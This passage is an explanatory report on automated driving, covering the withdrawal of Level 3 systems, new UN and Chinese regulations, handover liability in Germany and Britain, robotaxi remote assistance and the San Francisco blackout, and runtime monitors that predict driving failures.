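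Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the facelifted S-Class for 2026. Its representatives told WardsAuto that it did so because makers need state-by-state approval for Level 3 systems in the United States, and because it had reconsidered the system's value to customers. BMW would drop Personal Pilot L3 with the April 2026 facelift of the 7 Series, according to a report in the German trade paper Automobilwoche cited by electrive. The technology was expensive, particularly the lidar, and drivers could use it in few situations.

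The prices make this plausible. BMW's supervised replacement is expected to cost €1,450, less than a quarter of the €6,000 price of Personal Pilot L3, and it also works in faster traffic. Suppose an owner keeps the car for five years and spends 40 hours a year in motorway jams where Personal Pilot L3 would work. Being allowed to look away from the road then costs €30 an hour. Some executives would pay that, but they are a small market for a system that is expensive to develop.

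A less charitable explanation, which has some merit, is that the makers never solved the handover problem. If the rules had been the obstacle in Europe, one would expect faster systems after the regulation began allowing 130 km/h in January 2023, yet neither company sold a Level 3 system that went that fast. The obstacle was partly hardware. WardsAuto reports that Mercedes mainly has to add full redundancy in the steering, brakes and power supply to get from its new supervised system to Level 3. A Level 3 car needs this duplicate equipment because its driver is not ready to take over the moment something breaks, so some of the cost that makers complain about comes from the handover itself.

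However, neither maker gave drivers failing to take over as a reason, and neither report cites crashes during transitions. Mercedes would also be unlikely to plan a faster Level 3 system if it had concluded that people cannot take over safely. The commercial explanation is better supported. The withdrawals provide very little evidence about whether handovers work at motorway speed, because handovers were hardly tested at that speed in the cars on sale.

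Mercedes's planned successor to Drive Pilot would run at up to 81 mph (130 km/h). The company wants to build it on the sensors and central computer of its supervised system, which already include a lidar in the version described by WardsAuto. Sharing this equipment should lower the extra cost of Level 3, and the higher top speed would let owners use the system on an ordinary motorway journey. But the higher speed would also remove the conditions that made Drive Pilot's handovers gentle. Mercedes is also developing a driverless system, with trials of an S-Class robotaxi in Abu Dhabi, so it is not relying solely on systems that call the driver back.

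### The new UN regulation and the Chinese standard

The rules that the UN forum adopted in June 2026 apply to automated driving systems in general, whereas Regulation 157 covers one kind of system on one kind of road. The new rules are not yet in force. In the formal notice to the countries concerned, dated 30 July, the text is still a draft with the provisional number 185 (United Nations, 2026). The draft will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, by the end of January 2027, and it will take effect on adoption.

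The agreement has 62 parties, according to The Korea Herald, so thirteen would have to object to block the rules. That seems unlikely after a unanimous vote in which more than half of the parties took part. The United States, Canada and China do not belong to this agreement. They voted to add identical rules to a second agreement, under which one country's approval does not bind the others.

The new regulation's general safety standard is that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human, UN News (2026) reports. Makers must provide evidence of this from simulations, track tests and trials on real roads, and the car must record safety-relevant data. Makers must also keep monitoring the system's performance after sale, which could reveal a pattern of bad handovers that the approval tests missed.

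The new rules still allow a human fallback. Draft guidance that the United Kingdom submitted in April 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, describes a class of features that can transfer control to a "fallback user". Under the guidance, a system has to detect and respond to instructions from police officers and others who direct traffic, such as an order to pull over or avoid a road. A car in this class may respond by handing over to the user, while other cars need a different strategy, such as help from a remote person. According to GlobalAutoRegs, delegates were still amending the fallback requirements shortly before the vote.

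GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes a plan to exempt a lane-keeping system from Regulation 157 if it is already approved under the new regulation. The maker of a new motorway system could then choose between the two regulations, and the sequence with fixed four-second and ten-second points would no longer be the only way to gain approval.

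In July 2026 China published a binding national standard for Levels 3 and 4, GB 44721-2026, which takes effect in July 2027. A few weeks before publication, the industry ministry said that the national rules would build on the global regulation and add more detailed technical requirements, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). The national rules set separate minimum safety requirements for different levels of automation and add standardised test scenarios, according to Wang's *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026).

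The ministry emphasised training and informing users so that they do not misuse the system or trust it too much. This is a useful addition to an alarm, because a driver who has never practised a takeover may not know what to do when the alarm sounds. It matters more in a country where, as Wang reports, over 60 per cent of new cars have advanced driver assistance. Many buyers will come to Level 3 from a supervised system that looks much the same from the driver's seat but in which they must keep watching the road.

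### Who is responsible before, during and after the demand

Technical regulations do not settle who is at fault when a handover goes wrong, so Germany addressed this in 2017 by amending its Road Traffic Act. Under the Act, the person who switches on a Level 3 system remains the driver in law even while the system steers, but may turn away from the traffic if they stay alert enough to take over. They must take over without culpable delay when the system issues a takeover request. They must also take over without a request if they notice, or if obvious circumstances should have made them notice, that the conditions for using the system no longer hold.

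Great Britain takes a different approach in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. While an authorised system drives, the person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge" and is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives. That person must still hold a licence, be fit to drive and take responsibility for things such as insurance. A company, the authorised self-driving entity, answers to the regulator for the driving. A transition demand must give the user a set period to take control that is long enough to prepare, and the car must keep driving safely and legally throughout that period. The government aims to bring the full scheme into operation in the second half of 2027.

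| Stage | Germany | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| The system is driving and has made no demand | The person may look away but must remain ready, and must react to obvious problems | The user-in-charge is immune from offences that arise from the driving |
| The demand is under way | The driver must take over without culpable delay | The immunity continues until the period ends or the user takes control |
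| The person has taken over | The driver is responsible, as in any other car | The driver is responsible, as in any other car |
| Nobody has taken over in time | The driver has breached the duty to take over | The immunity has ended, even if the car is still bringing itself to a stop |

Suppose a car demands a takeover, the driver does nothing, and the car hits another vehicle after seven seconds. If the British transition period is ten seconds, the user-in-charge is still immune. A German court would have to decide whether seven seconds was a culpable delay, since the German Act gives no figure. If the collision happens after twelve seconds, while the car is braking by itself in its lane, the British user is no longer immune.

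Compensation is decided separately from blame. In Germany the registered keeper is strictly liable, so the keeper's insurer normally pays the victim and may then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The driver is also personally liable unless he can show that he was not at fault. In Britain, under a 2018 Act, the insurer pays first when a car that was driving itself causes an accident, and can then claim against whoever was responsible. Carmakers cite liability as a reason to avoid Level 3, and under these rules that liability will often take the form of a claim from an insurer.

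All of this depends on knowing who was driving at a given second. The original text of Regulation 157 required the car to record each activation, deactivation and transition demand, along with its cause. UNECE distinguishes between causes: planned events, unplanned events, an unavailable driver, an empty seat or unfastened seat belt, and a system failure. If a driver says that no alarm sounded, the claim can be checked against the car's record.

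After a silent failure, that record contains no transition demand. If the car at the roadworks steers toward the barrier while its driver reads, a user-in-charge in Britain keeps the immunity because the system issued no demand to take over. In Germany, the driver could still be at fault if the problem was obvious enough. A court would have to decide how much a driver should notice when the law allows them to look away from the road.

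## The case for a car that does not need the driver back

Nobody inside a driverless (Level 4) car has to notice anything, so the question of how much a person who is looking away should notice does not arise. Supporters of this design point out that a Level 3 driver may fall asleep or faint, so a Level 3 car already needs a way to stop by itself. They argue that if this stop is safe, the car doesn't need a driver at all, and if it isn't, the car is unsafe whenever the driver fails to respond.

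This asks a lot of the stop. In the formula for Level 3 risk, $n$ was the share of takeover requests that go unanswered. Without a driver, $n$ is 1 and the formula shrinks to

$$R = s + r\,c_{\text{stop}}$$

where $r$ is now the rate at which the car has to stop because it cannot continue. Under the same invented figures as before, the car stops once every 100 km and one stop in 1,000 ends in a crash, which makes one crash every 100,000 km. Handovers in the Level 3 example caused one every five million kilometres, so the driverless car does fifty times worse. A maker therefore cannot just take the driver out of a Level 3 car. The stops have to become far rarer or far safer.

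### Google's trials with its own employees

Google came to favour driverless cars after testing a system that needed the driver's attention. In the autumn of 2012 its self-driving project, which later became the company Waymo, lent Lexus cars to employees from outside the team for the motorway part of their commute. Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) describes how the volunteers drove onto the motorway themselves, settled into one lane and switched the system on. They had promised in writing to pay attention all the time, and they knew that a camera was filming them. They found the commute less tiring, but their attention drifted. One turned round at 65 mph (105 km/h) to search the back seat for his laptop so that he could charge his phone.

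John Krafcik, who became the project's chief executive in 2015, later showed reporters videos of employees napping, putting on make-up and fiddling with their phones at up to 56 mph. According to Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (2017), the company gave up on handovers a couple of days after the napping incident. Krafcik said in 2020 that it had ended that work after only a few weeks (Crider, 2020). Waymo dated the filmed tests to 2013, so there may have been more than one round of tests.

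Google didn't publish the number of volunteers or how often they looked away, so we can't tell how common this was. The trials also tested how people supervise a car, as at Level 2, rather than how they take over on request. Krafcik nevertheless concluded that an alarm would not be enough, because people who had stopped watching had "lost contextual awareness" and would struggle to take over. His conclusion is plausible, but the videos don't establish it.

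Google's 2015 account relies on outside research into how drivers take back control, including a study for NHTSA in which some participants took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert and take control. A car at 65 mph covers almost 500 metres in that time. Google also wanted to carry people who cannot drive, including blind passengers, who could not take over if the car requested it. By 2017 its passengers had two driving controls, a button to start the ride and another to ask the car to pull over.

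### What a driverless car does when it is unsure

Seven American companies explained how their vehicles handle uncertain situations in letters to US Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. Waymo, the leading robotaxi operator among them, was by then running more than 3,000 cars in six cities and providing over 400,000 paid trips a week.

Suppose a robotaxi reaches a pick-up area where temporary signs and parked vans block its lane. It slows down and stops if it finds no safe path. It then sends a request to a remote centre with its sensor data. At the robotaxi company Motional, the car also sends a proposed plan, which the remote agent can approve or replace, for instance with two lane changes around the blockage. The car checks the agent's suggestion against its sensors as it carries it out, and waits or refuses if something is in the way. If the agent cannot solve the problem,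 the car stays where it is and Motional may send someone to it.

A car can also request help while it keeps driving. According to Waymo's letter, its cars send requests even in some situations where they could proceed confidently, and they resolve the vast majority before an agent replies. Most requests therefore don't lead to a stop, which is how a driverless service keeps $r$ low.

With better software, a car no longer needs remote help in some situations. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of Motional's remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent by 2026. These are shares, so they don't measure how far the total number of requests fell.

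Interiano (2026), writing for the trucking company Aurora in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, says that a truck must remain safe even if no specialist responds, for example by pulling off the motorway. Remote help is also too slow for emergencies. Waymo's agents usually take seconds to answer, so when a child appears in front of the car, as happened in Santa Monica in January 2026, the car has to brake by itself.

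### Advising a car and driving it from a distance

Remote assistance leaves the driving to the car, whereas in remote driving a person steers, brakes and accelerates over a data link, so any delay affects the driving directly. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on his inquiry, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 50 km/h, the car moves about four metres in that time. The remote driver sees a picture that is already out of date, and the command to brake takes more time to reach the car.

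An adviser can tolerate a longer delay because the car is still responsible for avoiding collisions. If a cyclist rides into the suggested path before the advice arrives, the car should detect the cyclist and wait. The danger is an error in the advice that the car cannot detect.

A limited view is also a bigger problem for a remote driver than for a remote adviser. The driver needs to see everything that might cross the car's path for as long as the car is moving, while the adviser may need to see only enough to answer one question, such as whether the object ahead is an empty bag. Both depend largely on the car's own cameras and other sensors. Neither can lean forward to see past a parked lorry, and a dirty lens could mislead them as well as the software.

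Of the seven companies, only Tesla says that it allows remote driving. As a last resort, its staff may take control of a stationary car and drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h) to move it out of a bad position. At that speed, the car travels about 1.3 metres during a 300-millisecond delay.

Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has a tool that is close to it. If a car stops in the lane next to the hard shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo had never used the tool outside training when it wrote to the senator.

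### What the Senate inquiry learned

Markey opened his inquiry on 3 February 2026 with 14 questions to each company, and his office published its report on 31 March. The companies gave these details in their letters and in later correspondence:

| Company | Can a remote person drive the vehicle? | Where the remote staff work | One-way signal delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not disclosed |
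| May Mobility | No | Michigan | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | No | Nevada | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | No | United States | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Yes, up to 10 mph as a last resort | Texas and California | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | No, apart from the 2 mph tool | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | No | United States | 333 ms at worst |

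Waymo has about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time, roughly one for every 43 cars, and about half are in the Philippines. Those agents hold Philippine driving licences, while the other companies generally require American ones. Senator Edward J. Markey's office considers this a safety risk because road rules differ between countries. Waymo says it trains these agents on local road rules, tests them for each type of request and leaves the most complex tasks to a team in the United States.

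Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's shifts last under eight hours, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Waymo randomly tests 45 per cent of its agents for drugs and alcohol every three months.

The senator's office also argues that distance makes remote help less reliable, and points to Waymo's longer delay from abroad. Waymo answers that the route through the network matters more than distance, since its two American centres have the same delay despite being over 1,000 miles apart. Waymo's argument is stronger, at least for remote assistance, because an extra tenth of a second makes little difference when the agent takes several seconds to look at the scene and reply. The wait for a free agent can be much longer, and a table of signal delays doesn't include it.

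All seven companies refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene. Waymo called the figure a trade secret. May Mobility said comparisons could mislead because companies measure it differently. That is a fair point about raw requests, since some of Waymo's cars request help when they could have continued without it. But the companies could count the requests that leave a car stopped until a person answers. That number would be easier to compare, and a city could learn much more from it about what might happen in an emergency.

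The companies also said that their vehicles would reject unsafe advice. But the inquiry cites a finding by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. A check for obstacles may not catch such a mistake, because passing the bus is illegal even when the road beside it is clear.

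Senator Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's practices and promised legislation on the location and qualifications of remote staff, signal delay, and reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but in some cases the car sends a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the company introduced these checks out of caution in its early days and that they had worked in smaller power cuts.

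Waymo (2026) gives a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. The first traffic signals failed around noon, and the cars coped without notable problems for some hours. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose well above normal and answers began to take longer. Some cars stood at dark junctions while they waited, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5.55 pm.

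Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. Over 96 per cent of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve the car. Waymo notes that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Its cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the software could usually handle them.

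According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. An ambulance lost 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one call spent 53 minutes on hold. As with remote assistance, a single event had created more calls than the hotline's staff could answer.

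Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That seems mostly right, although the rule that made a car wait for confirmation was part of the system's design.

Waymo has since added an alert that warns its staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. It can also mark a region as without power, so that cars there have more context and send fewer requests. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company apologised and said it had increased training for its hotline staff and set up a way to prioritise urgent problems. It would not say when it would have more capacity to respond.

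### Why help runs out when every car asks at once

To see how this can happen, suppose 20 remote agents serve 800 cars and each answer takes an agent 30 seconds. These numbers are invented, but roughly on the scale of San Francisco. Together the agents can answer 40 requests a minute. On an ordinary day each car needs an answer once in 40 minutes of driving, so about 20 requests arrive every minute and half of the agents are free on average. If the requests arrive independently, a standard queueing formula (Erlang C) gives a chance of about 0.4 per cent that a car finds every agent busy. A car that has to queue waits about three seconds on average.

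Then the power fails, and each car needs an answer after every ten minutes of driving. At first 80 requests arrive every minute, twice as many as the agents can handle. After ten minutes about 250 cars are standing still. The number levels off at around 400, half the fleet, and it does so only because a car that is already waiting sends no new requests. Once the queue has settled, the average time from request to answer is

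$$W = \frac{N}{\mu} - T = \frac{800}{40} - 10 = 10 \text{ minutes}$$

where $N$ is the number of cars, $\mu$ is the number of requests the agents can answer per minute, and $T$ is the driving time between requests in minutes.

Demand per car has risen fourfold, but the wait for an answer has risen twentyfold, from half a minute to ten minutes. The agents could have handled almost twice the ordinary demand with little delay, so a company that looks only at ordinary days or small power cuts may see no sign of trouble. Staffing for average demand works as long as cars run into difficulties independently, but a power cut gives them all the same difficulty at once.

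An operator can change any of the three quantities. Doubling the number of agents would remove nearly all of the wait, though three-quarters of them would then be idle on an ordinary day. Taking half the cars off the road or letting cars cross half of the dark signals without sending a request would do about as much. Waymo reduced $N$ when it suspended its service that evening, and its new blackout marking should increase $T$. Zoox told the senator that it monitors its remote staff's workload in real time. When staff have too much to do, it offers fewer cars, brings in more staff or transfers requests to another centre.

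### When stopping is the danger

The main objection to driverless cars is that a stop can do harm, at a city junction as well as in a motorway lane, as the delayed ambulance shows. Pulling over can be dangerous too. In 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian while trying to leave the road. A stop can also affect other cars. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so clearing the jam could mean moving particular cars first. That is hard for a system that treats every car separately.

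The companies reply that their vehicles do more than brake and wait. If a Waymo car loses its connection, it can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. Motional's cars move to a safe position or come to a controlled stop, depending on the road. Tesla can drive a stuck car remotely at low speed, and Waymo has its 2 mph tool for the same purpose.

Most of these measures are for a broken connection or a single stranded car. In San Francisco the agents were still answering, but late, and Waymo says its cars wait until an agent has dealt with the request. Aurora's rule suits that problem better, because its trucks carry out a safe manoeuvre if no specialist responds "for whatever reason". A robotaxi could have a similar time limit, after which it would clear the junction and park. This is harder in a city than on a motorway with a hard shoulder, and in gridlock the car may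 have nowhere to go.

Waymo's broader defence is its crash record. It says that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers in the same areas. Although the comparison is Waymo's own, the difference is large, and it is the strongest practical argument for removing the driver. The crash record would not include a patient harmed because a stationary robotaxi delayed an ambulance, so regulators need a separate measure for obstruction.

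In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should make a company that has handled a blackout badly prove that it can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could block roads and bring down the mobile network as well as the traffic lights, so marking a region as without power would solve only part of the problem. According to KQED, Bilal Mahmood, one of the city supervisors who called the March hearing, has since submitted an inquiry about another traffic breakdown, on 4 July 2026.

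## How a car can notice that its model of the road is wrong

The robotaxis that stopped at San Francisco's dark traffic lights had detected something unusual, but if the software misses a problem, no fallback starts. Carmakers and researchers therefore add runtime monitors, components that check whether the main system is still reliable as the car drives.

Koopman and a colleague proposed in 2016 that engineers separate the part of a car that drives from the part that checks the driving. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) follows this design. Its monitor estimates the risk of a collision, and a separate rule determines the response, such as braking. Monitors differ mainly in what they compare, and each comparison leaves some errors undetected.

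### Checking the sensors and the map

A sensor-health check uses a sensor's raw data and status messages. The software compares measurements such as image contrast, the number of laser pulses that return and the time since the last message with their normal ranges. It then outputs a fault flag or an estimate of how far the sensor can still detect objects. If a camera's picture stays identical while the wheels turn, the camera has probably frozen. NHTSA's Tesla investigation concerns this kind of check. The check cannot detect when the software misinterprets a clear image, so a sharp picture of an overturned lorry would pass even if the software failed to recognise the lorry.

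A cross-check compares two sources of information about the road, such as two sensors or a sensor and a stored map. To compare sensors, the software places the objects detected by the camera, radar and lidar on a common grid and looks for any object that one sensor detects and another misses, even though nothing blocks its view. To check against a map, the software measures the gap between the mapped lane and the observed one. A mismatch shows that one source is wrong, but not which. If the observed lane differs from the map, for example, roadworks may have moved the lane, or the camera may have estimated its position poorly.

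How large a gap should set off an alarm depends on how accurately the car can observe the lane. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) examined LaneSegNet, a neural network that draws the surrounding lanes from camera images. Over 4,439 test frames, the lanes it drew near the car were off by an average of half a metre, by the distance measure they used. An alarm set at half a metre would go off constantly, but the two-metre shift at the roadworks would stand out. The cross-check fails when both sources contain the same error, as when glare hides the orange paint.

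### Measuring doubt and unfamiliarity

A neural network can attach a high probability to a wrong answer, so researchers estimate its uncertainty from repeated answers. In an ensemble, they train several networks from different random starting points and run them all on the same images. A cheaper method, Monte Carlo dropout, runs one network several times and switches off a random selection of its units on each pass. If the $K$ answers are planned positions $y_1,\dots,y_K$ a few seconds ahead, a simple measure of uncertainty is their spread around the average position $\bar{y}$:

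$$u = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert y_k-\bar{y}\rVert^2$$

The monitor raises an alarm when $u$ exceeds a set value. It cannot detect an error that all the networks make, and networks trained on the same data often make the same errors.

Researchers commonly grade monitors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal scene. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. Xiong and colleagues tested several methods on nuScenes, a public set of recorded drives. For a planner called UniAD, the spread under dropout predicted collisions with an AUROC of only 0.64. A vote among five retrained versions of the planner on whether the path would overlap with other traffic reached 0.82. On another planner, VAD, the same method reached 0.70.

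Novelty detectors compare the current scene with the training data. Some fit a statistical distribution to the training scenes and calculate how improbable the new one is. Others use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, usually badly if the image is unfamiliar. Both methods produce a novelty score, which does not always reflect how dangerous the scene is. A strangely painted bus may raise the score even though it is harmless, and the score may stay low at an ordinary junction where the planner often fails.

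Advani and colleagues found that novelty was of some use for LaneSegNet, with an AUROC of up to 0.73 for poorly drawn lanes. It was nearly useless for planning failures in VAD, where novelty in the front-camera features scored 0.500 and novelty in the planner's overhead view of the scene scored 0.526. A detector of strange scenes therefore can't be assumed to detect bad plans.

### Comparing predictions with what happened

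A monitor can store each of the car's predictions and compare it with what the sensors measure a moment later. If $\hat{z}$ is the position predicted for a vehicle, $z$ the measured position and $\sigma$ the usual size of the error, the monitor calculates

$$r = \frac{|z-\hat{z}|}{\sigma}$$

and raises an alarm when $r$ passes a limit, often about 3.

Suppose the usual error is 0.3 metres and the van that unexpectedly pulls out of a junction accelerates at 2 m/s². The van takes about 0.95 seconds to move the 0.9 metres that trigger the alarm, and in that time a car at 50 km/h covers 13 metres.

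A monitor can also compare the car's successive plans, since a path that keeps jumping sideways suggests an unstable world model. Advani and colleagues cite earlier work that used sequences of planned paths to predict when an automated system would disengage. All these consistency checks have trouble with objects that the software never detected. If the model shows open road where a lorry lies, and the next frame repeats the mistake, the prediction matches the observation and the monitor finds no error.

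### Checking that the car can still stop

A reachability check tests whether the car could still stop safely after carrying out the next piece of its plan. Its inputs are the planned path, the free space in the world model, the car's braking ability and the possible movements of other road users. For an empty lane, the test reduces to

$$v\,\Delta t + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le d_{\text{free}}$$

where $v$ is the speed, $\Delta t$ the time until the next check, $a$ the braking rate and $d_{\text{free}}$ the length of road that the sensors confirm is clear. With braking at 6 m/s² and ten checks a second, a car at 130 km/h needs 112 metres. If fog cuts the confirmed free road to 80 metres, the car fails the test until it slows to about 109 km/h.

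When a plan passes the check, the car carries it out and stores a stopping manoeuvre to follow it. If the next plan fails, the car performs that stored stop, so it always has a verified way to come to rest. This is the closest that any monitor comes to a guarantee, but it depends on the inputs. If the software misses a lorry, the check treats the space it occupies as free road. Xiong and colleagues point out that such checks also need accurate predictions of other road users, which many modern planners do not provide.

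The calculation can be very fast. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a related monitor that rejects any command whose predicted consequences fall outside a permitted region. Its main focus is whether the car completes its mission, such as reaching a required checkpoint. In the paper's simulations, a simpler monitor that predicts only driving risk took less than 0.1 milliseconds per step.

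### How a learned failure predictor works

A learned failure predictor is a network trained on another network's mistakes. Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, believed theirs was the first for automated driving. Later predictors follow much the same steps.

The researchers began with a simple driving model. Four times a second, it used the latest images from a front-facing camera, along with recent speeds and steering angles, to produce a speed and a steering-wheel angle. They split about 150,000 short sequences from drives in Switzerland into thirds, using one to train the driving model, one to train the failure predictor and one to test both. The predictor needed separate training data because a model makes unusually few errors on the examples it learned from, so a predictor trained on those examples would underestimate how often the model fails.

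Next they had to define a failure. They compared the model's output with what the human driver did at the same moment and set

$$g_t = 1 \quad \text{if} \quad |A_t-\hat{A}_t| \ge T_a \ \text{ or } \ |S_t-\hat{S}_t| \ge T_s$$

and $g_t=0$ otherwise. Here $A_t$ and $S_t$ are the human's steering angle and speed, and the hats mark the model's values. The thresholds $T_a$ and $T_s$ were 5 degrees and 2 km/h in the strictest version and 10 degrees and 5 km/h in the loosest.

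A warning at the moment of failure would be useless, so the predictor learned a label that looks ahead:

$$G_t = \max(g_t, g_{t+1}, \dots, g_{t+8})$$

A scene is labeled "hazardous" if the driving model fails at any time over the next two seconds, which are divided into eight quarter-second steps. Otherwise, it is labeled "safe". Suppose a driver turns the wheel 14 degrees to pass a parked van and the model outputs only 2 degrees. This counts as a failure under every threshold. The frames from the two seconds before it are also labeled hazardous, so the predictor learns to associate the approach to the van with failure.

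The predictor had almost the same structure as the driving model, but its output was a choice between safe and hazardous. In the test, the researchers handed the scenes with the highest hazard scores to the human. They compared this with a schedule that gave the human the same share of the driving at regular intervals. The gains in safety over that schedule were:

| Share of driving done by the human | Failure means 5° or 2 km/h | Failure means 7° or 3 km/h | Failure means 10° or 5 km/h |
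|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +6.9% | +23.1% | +52.5% |
| 25% | +19.0% | +64.7% | +153.7% |
| 40% | +34.9% | +116.2% | +349.9% |

Hecker and colleagues give no formula for these gains, but the figures make sense as a comparison of the failures that remain. They cannot measure extra failures avoided, because a regular schedule with 40 per cent human driving already avoids about 40 per cent of failures, and 349.9 per cent more would exceed the total. If the figures compare remaining failures, then when the human does a quarter of the driving, 75 per cent of failures remain under the regular schedule. The predictor cuts this to about 30 per cent under the loosest definition and 63 per cent under the strictest. It also did better than a monitor based on dropout.

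The result showed that failures are partly predictable, but the predictor needs more work before it could be used as a warning system. The labels measure disagreement with one human driver, who may have preferred a different speed. Many failures occurred at junctions, partly because the driving model was not given the route and so had no information about which way the driver meant to turn. In the test, the human took over instantly and by definition made no mistakes. Real drivers need about three seconds on average to take over, which is longer than the predictor's two-second window. Few would pay for a system that hands control back to them for a quarter of every journey.

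The researchers also found it hard to tell why the predictor had classed a scene as hazardous. *Automated Failure-Mode Clustering and Labeling for Informed Car-To-Driver Handover in Autonomous Vehicles* (Tabrez, Luebbers and Hayes, 2020) proposed a way to name the cause. The car would simulate many possible futures, group those with similar outcomes and pick out any group that was both likely and bad. It would then search for the shortest description that fits the group and give the driver that instead of a general alarm. The paper presented this as a plan, without results.

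### Monitors for end-to-end planners

Recent research concentrates on end-to-end planners, in which a single trained model turns sensor data into a path. Xiong and colleagues left four such planners unchanged and trained a small network, RiskMonitor, on their outputs to predict failures, defined as plans that came within one metre of another road user. The better version of RiskMonitor uses the planner's internal data and the distances between the planned path and the predicted paths of nearby road users. After training on 700 recorded scenes, it reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.91 on 150 other scenes across all four planners. A plain geometric test for overlapping paths reached 0.72 to 0.79.

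They also connected the monitor to the brakes in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that recreates real streets and adds dangerous situations. UniAD crashed in 63.9 per cent of runs on its own, and in 23.7 per cent when a high risk score made the car brake to a standstill. This is better evidence than a high AUROC, because it shows that many of the alarms came early enough for braking to help.

Advani and colleagues tested whether a monitor needs access to the planner's internal data. They counted VAD's three-second plan as a failure when it differed from the human driver's path by more than two metres on average. A monitor that used VAD's internal planning data scored 0.868, while one that used only the car's own motion, the navigation command and the planned path scored 0.924. Adding the internal data to the second monitor brought no measurable gain. If this holds for other planners, a supplier or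 regulator could build a good monitor without access to the internals of the carmaker's software.

Under a definition of failure that also included collisions, 31.4 per cent of the frames were failures. Rejecting the 20 per cent of frames with the highest scores reduced the failure rate among the rest to 17.1 per cent. The rejected frames therefore contained more than half of all failures.

But the monitors succeeded partly by recognising bends. For errors of more than 10 degrees in the car's direction, they scored up to 0.925. The navigation command alone, such as "turn left", scored 0.795, because these errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. Within sharp curves, every monitor performed close to chance. A system that warns at every bend is of little use to a driver if it can't tell which bends the car will get wrong.

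*ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that switches control from the planner to a cautious, rule-based software driver when enough of its recent checks find a hazard. It extrapolates the motion of the car and everyone around it for three seconds and looks for overlaps, enlarging the outlines of other vehicles to as much as double their size to allow for growing error. It also looks for missed stop signs and red lights, and for a car stuck in a dangerous place. The planner gets control back only after an unbroken run of clear checks. On 240 simulated routes with three planners, the system prevented 64 per cent of violations.

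They grade the takeover decisions with an F₃ score, which gives much more weight to catching violations than to avoiding needless takeovers, and report a score of 0.899. A monitor that caught every violation would reach that score even if slightly more than half of its takeovers were needless. Such a monitor may be acceptable for switching control between two computer programs, but it would be a poor basis for deciding when to interrupt a person.

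### Monitors that use vision-language models

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Because it learns from a wide range of material, it may recognise situations that are rare in driving data, such as traffic lights lying on the back of a lorry.

Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, propose running such a model once or twice a second beside the main system and starting a fail-safe handover when it finds an anomaly. They compressed a model from Nvidia so that it answered in about half a second, some fifty times faster than before. Another compression method made the model too unreliable to serve as a monitor, as it found only 10.6 per cent of the anomalies.

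Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, test a monitor that works in two steps. A vision-language model receives video that stops before the outcome and predicts what the scene requires, for example that the car should stop. The monitor then compares this prediction with what the car does. On 235 computer-generated clips, with the video cut off 2.5 seconds early, it caught 77 per cent of inappropriate actions and wrongly flagged 12 per cent of appropriate ones. A one-step version that used only the video caught 54 per cent and wrongly flagged 7 per cent. Not all of the 2.5 seconds is warning time, because the comparison also needs the car's actual movement.

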